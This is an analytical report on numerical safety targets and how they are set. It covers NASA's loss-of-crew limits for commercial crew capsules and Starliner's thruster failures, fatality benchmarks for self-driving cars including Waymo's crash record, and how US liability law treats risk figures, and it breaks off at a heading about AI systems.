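In 2009 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, urged NASA to state how much risk to a crew was acceptable. NASA was giving developers more freedom to choose their own safety features, and the panel thought this would work only if everyone agreed on what "sufficiently safe" meant. *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen, 2011) describes NASA's response. The agency set a threshold for the highest risk it would tolerate and a stricter long-term goal. It expected continued safety improvements to spacecraft that fell between the two.

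*NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that a May 2011 memo set the risk threshold for flights to the space station at 1 in 150. The Commercial Crew Program then adopted a stricter limit, a 1 in 270 probability that a mission kills or permanently disables at least one crew member, and wrote it into its 2014 contracts with Boeing and SpaceX. NASA's estimate of this risk for the last Shuttle flights was three times as high.

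Ed Mango, who managed the programme, explained the limit of 1 in 270 for the whole mission in an interview with Boing Boing (2011). NASA wanted a risk of no more than 1 in 500 for ascent and, separately, 1 in 500 for the return through the atmosphere, so that a company with a very safe launch could not economise on protection during descent. The limit for the whole mission was less strict mainly because the capsule would spend 210 days in orbit, exposed to tiny meteoroids and space debris. Mango's account suggests that NASA chose 1 in 270 partly because debris made a stricter limit unrealistic. The limit was still demanding, because a capsule that only just met the ascent and return limits would have a total risk of 1 in 250, which is already too high, before counting debris.

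### How the choice of assumptions changed the result

A programme official told the safety panel that the probability of losing a crew was "a theoretical number", according to minutes quoted in NASASpaceflight's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (2015). Analysts calculated it by probabilistic risk assessment, and debris affected the result more than any other hazard. In 2014 NASA updated its debris model to cover more orbits, a wider range of debris sizes and the density of the material. The new model made the target harder to meet, although neither capsule had become more dangerous. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* quotes a warning from a 2017 panel meeting that the numbers "depend very heavily" on the debris model, which was only partly validated.

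Both companies responded by adding shielding. NASA also planned to use cameras on the space station to look for damage before a capsule returned, so the crew could wait for another spacecraft if necessary. An analyst who included these inspections would estimate a lower risk.

GAO found that different officials planned to use different limits and assumptions. Take an invented capsule that would lose 18 crews in 10,000 missions to hazards other than debris. Suppose that debris would destroy another 16 according to the old model and 36 according to the new one, and that inspections would prevent half of those losses. The same capsule would then pass some of NASA's tests and fail others:

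| NASA assessment | Limit | Debris model | Inspections counted | Result for the invented capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes | 1 in 278, pass |
| Programme office | 1 in 270 | Old | No | 1 in 294, pass |
| Contracting officer, if SpaceX built it | 1 in 270 | New | No | 1 in 185, fail |
| Contracting officer, if Boeing built it | 1 in 270 | Old | No | 1 in 294, pass |
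| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No | 1 in 185, fail |

GAO warned that NASA might certify a capsule without a clear record of how much risk it was accepting.

### The figure for the first crewed SpaceX flight

In its report for 2017, quoted in *Safety Panel Raises Concerns about SpaceX Falcon 9 Pressure Vessel*, the safety panel predicted that neither company would achieve a risk of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry, and that both would struggle to reach even 1 in 200 overall without counting inspections.

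In May 2020, days before SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts, NASA told Spaceflight Now that the risk of losing the crew was 1 in 276, and that the risk of the crew returning safely without reaching the station was 1 in 60. The required limit for losing the crew was 1 in 270, which differs from NASA's estimate by about one crew in 12,000 missions. The estimate relied on a debris model that was only partly validated and could not support such a fine distinction, so the charge of false precision is justified here.

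The 1-in-276 figure also included inspections, which the contract had excluded when GAO reviewed it. NASA had recorded in March 2020 that SpaceX met the contract requirement. It is unclear from these statements whether SpaceX had a second estimate without inspections or NASA had changed the rule. Mission length matters too, because the requirement assumed 210 days in orbit and NASA planned to keep this crew there for one to four months.

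NASA had improved its estimate partly by taking inspections into account, but it did then carry them out. Business Insider reported that the capsule had to pass one before it could bring the two astronauts home that August.

NASA will not be able to tell from flight experience whether Crew Dragon meets the target. By the rule of three, confirming that it does would take about 810 missions without losing a crew, and SpaceX had launched 13 crews to the station for NASA by February 2026.

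### A pass-or-fail test or a design tool

NASA officials told GAO that no earlier programme had used the loss-of-crew figure as a safety threshold. Under the 2011 memo, a capsule that missed the 1-in-150 threshold would trigger a review of whether to end the whole programme. The programme's manager repeatedly told GAO that the figure worked best as a design tool, and the safety panel cautioned against treating it as an absolute measure of operational risk.

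In its technical standard, which Groen quotes, NASA also warned that calculated values were not enough to show that a system was safe. Groen explained that most of the risk in a new design comes from mistakes and untested assumptions rather than random breakdowns, and that analysts cannot model many of the possible accidents. Past programmes often estimated the risk of a mature system, as though flights had already exposed such mistakes. The estimated risk for the first flight should be much higher. A requirement of 1 in 270 therefore means little unless it specifies which of these risks it limits.

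Designers can use the figure without settling that question. Extra shielding reduces the danger from debris under either model, even if the total risk estimate is wrong. A pass-or-fail test, however, depends on the total, and officials who want a programme to continue have a reason to prefer assumptions that produce a pass.

GAO recommended that NASA decide and document, before certifying either capsule, how it would judge the risk. NASA partly agreed, and it later recorded that each company had met its contract requirement. It also agreed to write down what it had learned from using the figure as a threshold, but by August 2025 it had not done so. Officials said they were waiting for Boeing's certification review.

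### What went wrong with Boeing's Starliner

In August 2019, NASA recorded that Boeing's Starliner capsule met the loss-of-crew requirement. On an uncrewed flight that December, Starliner failed to reach the space station. NASA and Boeing investigated two software coding errors and an unexpected loss of communication with the ground. Thrusters also failed on this flight and on a second uncrewed flight in 2022.

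Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Four recovered in time for it to dock, but NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. Another thruster failed during the return, leaving only one to control the capsule in that direction. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes NASA's investigators, who concluded that losing this last thruster "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

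Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. According to the investigators, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause.

The flight casts doubt on any calculation that assumed the thrusters would stay within their limits, because a failure rate measured at normal temperatures is a poor guide to how often an overheated thruster fails. But one flight without a death cannot disprove a risk estimate of 1 in 270. If severe overheating occurred on one mission in 50 and killed the crew in one case out of four, that hazard alone would add a risk of 1 in 200, which is higher than the target for all hazards combined.

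The pressures on NASA's staff would be even harder to include in a PRA. NASA admitted in February 2026 that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Some people the investigators interviewed felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe.

### Three ways a risk figure goes wrong

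The Shuttle managers asserted a number without analysis, which independent estimates would have exposed. Several estimates already existed for the main engines. The manufacturer's engineers put the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an outside consultant at 1 or 2 in 100, while NASA's managers again claimed 1 in 100,000. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds per flight, that is a risk of 1 in 500 for each engine, before counting known problems. Disagreement this large should have stopped anyone from relying on the managers' figure. But the NASA engineers reported to those managers, so an independent estimate would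 have helped only if someone outside the programme had seen it and been able to act on it.

People can also adjust the assumptions or the rules until a system passes, a form of Goodharting. A clear example is NASA's treatment of cracked turbine blades in the Shuttle's engines. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine it was certifying, and the aviation practice it followed counted a crack as a failure. After cracks appeared, NASA dropped the factor of two and allowed blades to run for as long as the earliest cracked set had run. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

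The evidence from commercial crew is weaker. The new debris model made the target harder to meet, and shielding and inspections reduced the actual risk. The danger was that NASA could choose among several combinations of limits and assumptions after seeing the results. It could have avoided this by fixing the method in advance, including the debris model, mission length and whether inspections counted. NASA would still have needed to replace the debris model when it became outdated, and to publish results from both the old and new models when it did.

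Starliner's overheating thrusters show that a risk figure can omit, or badly underestimate, what later fails. Publishing the assumptions might have helped, because an outside reviewer could have compared the temperatures assumed in the PRA with Boeing's test results. But such a review can catch only hazards that someone already knows about. In April 2019 a Crew Dragon exploded during a ground test. Propellant had leaked through a valve in the escape system, which was there to save astronauts if the rocket failed, and it struck the valve at high speed when the system pressurised. Engineers learned something new from the investigation about how titanium parts can ignite, so an independent analyst would probably have missed the hazard too. SpaceX replaced the valve and tested the new design twice before the capsule carried a crew.

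## Fatality targets for self-driving vehicles

As with NASA's crew capsules, nobody can confirm that self-driving cars meet a target for deaths before they enter service, because deaths are rare even with human drivers, who cause about one every 90 million miles in the United States. Once the cars are in service, they drive millions of miles a week, and researchers can compare their record with that of human drivers on the same streets. The robotaxi company Waymo now has enough data to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not yet enough to show the same for deaths.

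### The mileage needed before launch

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, took the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, drove 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

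That calculation assumes no deaths at all. A fleet that was only a little safer than human drivers would still kill people, and testers would have to distinguish its death rate from the human one. If H is the human rate and the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is:

n = (1 − A) / (A² × H) × (1.645 + 0.842)²

The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Because A is squared, small improvements take far more driving to detect. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars. With 5% fewer deaths, it would need 215 billion. More common harms need much less:

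| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles to match it, with no failures | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised this and similar estimates for relying on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The error matters most for large improvements. For cars with 80% fewer deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with at most two deaths allowed over that distance.

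Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before launch, and that simulation and other methods might not settle the question either. They recommended pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers shared liability, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. They also pointed out that the death rate for human drivers changes. In the US it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, partly because cars had improved, so a target of matching human drivers may become stricter over time.

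### Europe's figure of one death in 10 million hours

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk". It defines this as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers choose their own criteria for meeting this requirement, but a footnote suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

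Converting this to a rate per mile requires an average speed. At 25 miles per hour:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 25 = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, or 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles

This is a little over a third of the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used. At 60 miles per hour, the limit would fall to 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles, because a fixed hourly rate requires faster vehicles to be safer per mile. Showing compliance at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 750 million miles at the lower speed.

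The regulation does not require this. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) called the footnote "merely one example" and accepted other measures, such as deaths per kilometre or per trip. They suggested comparing a robotaxi with taxis and an automated shuttle with buses. They warned that general accident data include careless drivers, so a manufacturer might need a stricter limit to match competent and careful ones.

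The guidance describes several kinds of evidence that a manufacturer may offer before sale. One is to simulate dangerous situations and weight each by how often it occurs. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the simulated car kills the child in one run out of 10,000. This situation alone contributes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is the whole allowance. A simulator can repeat the situation many thousands of times, but the accuracy of the result depends on the list of situations, their estimated frequencies and the model of the car's sensors.

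Manufacturers can also replay recordings of entire real trips with a new version of the software to estimate how many collisions it would have had. They could instead break a failure into parts that are common enough to test. If a camera and a laser scanner each independently miss a stalled lorry once in 1,000 encounters, both miss it once in a million. Testers could then support the one-in-a-million figure with thousands of encounters instead of millions. But the sensors may not fail independently, since heavy rain can impair both at once.

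Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, check its argument and run their own tests on selected points. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the vehicles are performing as the authority expected. Manufacturers can largely choose the measure, the comparison and the simulation method, so they could select a combination that their vehicle passes. The yearly reports give some protection against this, because real crashes can contradict the estimate.

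### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, describes the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Some people had suggested a numerical standard instead, such as requiring vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or to match the safest few per cent of them.

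The department decided against this, mainly because demonstrating compliance would take a lot of data. It expected early British deployments to be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It also saw no good benchmark, because risk varies between types of road, official figures miss some collisions, and some police forces have had problems collecting data. Collision figures are also available only once vehicles are on the road, so the minister would not have them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

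These are strong arguments against using a number as a pass-or-fail test at launch, but weaker ones against having a number at all. The Act also requires the minister to report every year on how well the fleet is performing, including whether it is as safe as careful and competent drivers. That comparison needs a benchmark too, and one for careful drivers is harder to calculate than one for all drivers, because police may record that a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

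The department assumes that vehicles behaving like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. Examiners can observe behaviour before launch, but a car could pass every behavioural test and still have a fault that kills someone once in 10 million miles, about nine times the US human rate.

Participants in the department's workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low a standard. But important information can also be lost in a number. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned that comparisons with human drivers as a whole risk "masking important differences", since driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

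The department also wanted to match international rules. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted regulations that require automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and monitoring than on pass-or-fail criteria. The British consultation closed in September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

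### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence range |
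|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, with the human rate treated as known. This is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

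Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to anyone inside or outside its cars. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

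Waymo also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are in those comparisons.

A more serious limitation is that the average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted, and often drives an older car. Beating this average does not show that Waymo meets the British standard. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly addressed this problem. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the study did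 not separate careful drivers from careless ones.

Quartz (2026) reported another criticism, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The cities also have little snow, and the comparison does not adjust the human rate for time of day. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on country roads or in a northern winter. Waymo produced the comparison itself, but it publishes the data and identifies each crash so that other researchers can check the work.

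Human drivers would have had more than five times as many injury crashes, and none of these problems seems large enough to explain that difference. The data show that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver, as measured by injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

### Deaths, shared faults and new software

Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's three crashes in the most serious category may or may not have been fatal. The 95% upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none was fatal and 2.9 if all three were. Even the lower figure is slightly above the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, though the comparison is rough because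 the national rate counts deaths rather than fatal crashes and includes freeways and country roads.

Compliance with the European figure is harder to demonstrate. If Waymo's cars have averaged 25 miles per hour, they have driven for about 11 million hours. Even if there had been no deaths in that time, the record would rule out only fatality rates above 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly three times the suggested limit.

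How soon Waymo can confirm a reduction in deaths depends on how large the reduction is. Its previous update covered just over 220 million miles to the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, enough for a good chance of confirming an 80% reduction. Confirming a 20% reduction would take more than 50 years at the same pace.

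Serious injuries can serve as a subsidiary objective, much as core damage does for nuclear regulators. A 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injure or kill people suggests that deaths have fallen too. That inference could be wrong if the software makes rare but unusually deadly mistakes, such as failing to detect an obstacle at high speed. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans caused these crashes, so the simulations cannot show how often the software would cause deaths in ways that a human would not.

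The confidence ranges assume that crashes happen independently, but a bad update or a cyberattack could make all the cars fail on the same day. If such an event happened once in ten years, a thousand cars driving for one year would have about a 10% chance of experiencing it, the same as a single car, because adding cars does not add years in which it could occur.

New software also makes old miles less relevant. Waymo combines results from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Suppose a new version has 50% more injury crashes per mile than the average so far. In its first 10 million miles, it would have about ten injury crashes instead of seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human drivers would have had about 38, so the data would show that the new version was still safer than human drivers, but not that it was worse than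 earlier versions. Waymo therefore uses a safety case to approve each release and crash data as a later check. The UN rules avoid part of the problem because, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, they do not allow systems that modify themselves by learning while they drive.

### Why testing became possible after launch

Nobody could have shown before launch that Waymo's cars met a fatality target. If regulators had insisted on proof from road testing, the cars could not have collected most of the evidence that now exists. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* made the related argument in 2017 that cars in widespread use would travel more miles and improve faster.

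Waymo's cars repeat similar tasks millions of times, so results from one mile help predict results from the next. The safety improvement was also large. By the exact method, showing an 80% reduction in injuries takes about 8 million miles, compared with 161 million for a 20% reduction. If the cars had been only slightly safer than human drivers, the result might still be unclear.

The comparison also needed reliable counts for both the cars and human drivers. US regulators require companies to report every crash involving an automated vehicle in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, and can investigate if reports seem to be missing. A company cannot lawfully improve its record by leaving out bad crashes. Decades of police and traffic records already existed for human drivers, and without them Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would have been hard to interpret.

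Finally, a single crash usually harms only a few people, so regulators could allow the cars on the road before they knew the death rate. If the cars had been as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the 271 million miles, the same number as human drivers. If they had been ten times as dangerous, they would have had about 38 injury crashes in the first million miles, compared with about four for human drivers, and regulators could have stopped them then. A failure that affected every car at once might give no such warning.

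## Risk numbers as benchmarks in liability law

A regulator can monitor a robotaxi fleet's crash rate and suspend the fleet if the rate is too high, but a court has to decide whether the company should pay for a single crash that has already happened. Supporters of numerical safety targets argue that a published figure would help courts decide, even if the company could never prove that it met the figure. A target can be useful evidence, but it seldom settles the case, and companies have reason to fear how a jury would react to their numbers.

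### Negligence and the Hand formula

To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. They must show that each point is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the 95% or 99% confidence used in reliability testing. But the burden of proof is on the injured person, so a company that is sued does not have to prove that its product was safe.

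The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals court decision about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the harm if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if:

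B < P × L

Suppose a factory stores a corrosive chemical in a tank that has a 3 in 1,000 chance of leaking during its life. A $40,000 valve would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000, and a leak would do $30 million of harm. The valve would prevent expected harm of:

0.002 × $30,000,000 = $60,000

This benefit is more than the valve costs, so a factory that leaves the valve out is negligent. If the valve reduced the risk by only 1 in 1,000, the benefit would be $30,000 and the factory could reasonably leave it out.

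Suppose a regulator had set a target of no more than 5 leaks per 1,000 tanks. The factory would meet this target without the valve and still be negligent. Another factory might miss a very strict target without being negligent, because every remaining precaution would cost more than the harm it prevented. Courts cannot use a target and Hand's formula interchangeably, because a target limits the total risk, while the formula compares the cost and benefit of one more precaution.

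Hand did not assign a number to any of his three terms. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because crews were constantly moving barges in the busy wartime harbour. Rough estimates are enough when one side of the comparison is much larger than the other. If a $100 precaution could have prevented a $10 million loss, the court only has to believe that it would have reduced the probability of the loss by more than 1 in 100,000.

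Juries usually decide what was reasonable, and they may not reason as Hand did. In four experiments by Jaeger (2021), lay people's judgments depended on how others behaved and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, then gave 1,046 people the cost, probability and harm in each case. In one version, a farmer could have spent $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of destroying a neighbour's $4,000 barn. The expected loss was $800, but 44% of participants found the farmer negligent. In all five experiments, a higher probability of harm made the defendant seem more negligent than the formula would predict. When the defendant was a company, the cost of the precaution made no significant difference to their judgments.

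These results suggest that a stated probability can influence a jury. However, the lowest probability Jaeger tested was 0.2%, or 2,000 times one in a million. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that people eligible for jury service made particularly large errors when applying negligence rules to unlikely accidents with very large losses. Numerical targets for AI mostly concern accidents of that kind.

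### Compliance as evidence and as a complete defence

Most US courts treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that the company should have done more. A company that follows common practice can also be found liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tug without a working radio. Few tugs had one, but the court held the owner responsible because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

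If compliance is a complete defence, a company wins once it proves that it complied. US law comes close to this for some medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a device that passed the federal regulator's strictest review. The manufacturer only has to prove that the regulator approved the device, which is easy.

A complete defence works badly when it depends on a number that nobody can verify. If courts required proof that the risk was below one in a million, no developer could use the defence. If they accepted the developer's own estimate, the developer would have a strong reason to produce a low one, which could be worth billions of dollars. Legislators could avoid both problems by attaching the defence to something a court can check, such as whether the developer used a prescribed method and reported the results.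 A proposed statistical certificate for AI systems would also raise the question of what its holder had proved.

Breaking a mandatory safety rule has a stronger legal effect than complying with one. In most states, a violation establishes a lack of care if the rule was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred, but missing a voluntary target is only evidence of a lack of care. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoided such disputes during the trial period for its safety goals by barring people from litigating the goals in its hearings.

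### What the Benzene decision asked of a regulator

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about the risk at 10 parts per million. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit it considered feasible.

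The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of the nine justices that a safe workplace did not have to be free of risk, and that OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit before setting a new one. A fifth justice agreed with the outcome for a different reason.

Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to OSHA to decide about risks in between. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion.

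He also wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it did not need to calculate an exact probability or offer anything close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit and tighten the limit if the assumptions proved wrong.

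A risk estimate based on weak evidence can therefore justify a regulation, especially if it is far from the benchmark. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a risk estimate. Extrapolating from workers with heavier exposure, it calculated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 additional leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Even if that estimate was 50 times too high, the risk would still be almost 2 in 1,000. If OSHA had estimated 1.2 deaths per 1,000, a much smaller error could have reversed the conclusion. OSHA estimated that about 10 workers in 1,000 would still die from exposure at the new limit, so the limit did not bring the risk down to Stevens's figure.

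The decision is less helpful to a developer who wants to show that a risk is acceptably low. OSHA had to show that a danger existed, and it lost because it tried to make industry prove that none existed, without clear authority from Congress. Weak evidence hurts whichever side has to prove its case. An AI regulator with OSHA's powers could probably act on a well-supported expert estimate that a risk was large. A law that required developers to prove that a risk was below one in a million would amount to a ban if courts demanded strong evidence.

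### The Ford Pinto and General Motors

In 1972 a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The resulting fire killed the driver and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The judge reduced them to $3.5 million.

The case is famous for a calculation that Ford prepared in response to a proposed federal safety rule. Ford estimated that changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost $137.5 million. It estimated the benefit at $49.6 million, mostly from preventing 180 deaths that it valued at $200,000 each. The benefit would have exceeded the cost if Ford had valued each life at more than about $690,000. The $200,000 figure matched an estimate published by the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),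 but this did little to protect Ford's reputation.

The calculation concerned fires after rollovers, not rear impacts. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, wrote that lawyers nonetheless used it in court to portray Ford as callous. But according to law professor Gary Schwartz's 1991 history of the case, the judge ruled the document inadmissible as support for punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the reduced award on other evidence, which showed that Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger and that Ford had put off inexpensive repairs after weighing lives against profits. The case is therefore weaker evidence against formal risk analysis than its reputation suggests.

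A later case against General Motors (GM) is clearer. In 1973 a GM engineer also valued a life at $200,000, and calculated that preventing all fatal fuel fires would be worth $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, and the judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Their lawyers argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculated that, with a value of life drawn from economic research, the benefit of moving it would have been $77 per car, so a better analysis would have favored the move. But one juror objected to any use of statistics, complaining that to GM "we're just like numbers".

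### Viscusi's mock-juror experiments

Viscusi tested whether a company would fare better in court if its analysis was sound, first with 489 participants (Viscusi 2000, *Corporate Risk Analysis*) and then with 206 (Viscusi 2002, *Punitive Damages*). All were eligible for jury service, and each read one version of a case about a carmaker that had decided not to improve an electrical system. The improvement would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard jury instructions, then said whether they would add punitive damages and how much.

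| What the carmaker did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, as the courts had | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as NHTSA did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

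At NHTSA's value, the ten lives were worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost. By Hand's formula, the carmaker had acted reasonably, but participants who read this version gave the highest median award. Viscusi suggested that they treated $3 million as a starting point they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. An explanation of how such analysis had saved lives brought the median back to $1 million, so the effect may depend on how lawyers present the numbers.

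Viscusi's 2000 abstract reports that analysis also made punitive damages more frequent, while his 2015 article reports no change in frequency. Both report larger awards when the company placed a higher value on life. *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun's published reply, accepts the findings for the sake of argument but questions their interpretation. Jurors might sincerely reject trading lives for money, which would be a conflict of values rather than a mistake. MacCoun also thought that simulations like this could reveal a bias but not measure its size in real trials. Participants answered a survey without hearing cross-examination or talking with other jurors.

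### Why companies may avoid writing targets down

None of the mock jurors saw a maximum acceptable probability of harm, so the experiments do not directly show how a jury would treat a numerical safety target. But a target poses a similar danger to a company. A claimant's lawyer could multiply a target of one death per million users by the number of users and tell the jury that the company had planned for that many deaths. In another GM case, jurors who had heard about GM's analysis repeatedly told an interviewer that the company "knew" about the risk.

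Viscusi argued that GM probably stopped doing such analyses because of these verdicts. In 2014 GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, and the 315-page report it commissioned mentioned no safety studies. GM had also told its staff to avoid words such as "defect". This evidence is circumstantial, since a company can neglect safety for many reasons. Silence was also a poor legal strategy. GM initially linked 13 deaths to the switches. At the government's value of $9.1 million per life, preventing those deaths was worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall.

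A company that used a regulator's target could not be accused of choosing for itself how many deaths to accept. The target still might not satisfy a jury, judging by the $10 million median award against the carmaker that used NHTSA's figure. Judges may be more receptive. In *Miles v. Ford*, a Texas court overturned punitive damages over a seat-belt part because NHTSA had found similar parts acceptable.

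Viscusi proposed giving companies legal protection if they follow the government's methods for analysing risk and use the government's value of life. A company could then present its analysis in its defence, but a claimant could not introduce it separately. Companies would have much less reason to avoid putting their analyses in writing. But a company could also hide an analysis that made it look bad, unless it lost the protection when it ignored a result that favoured more safety.

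### Who would have to prove what about an AI system

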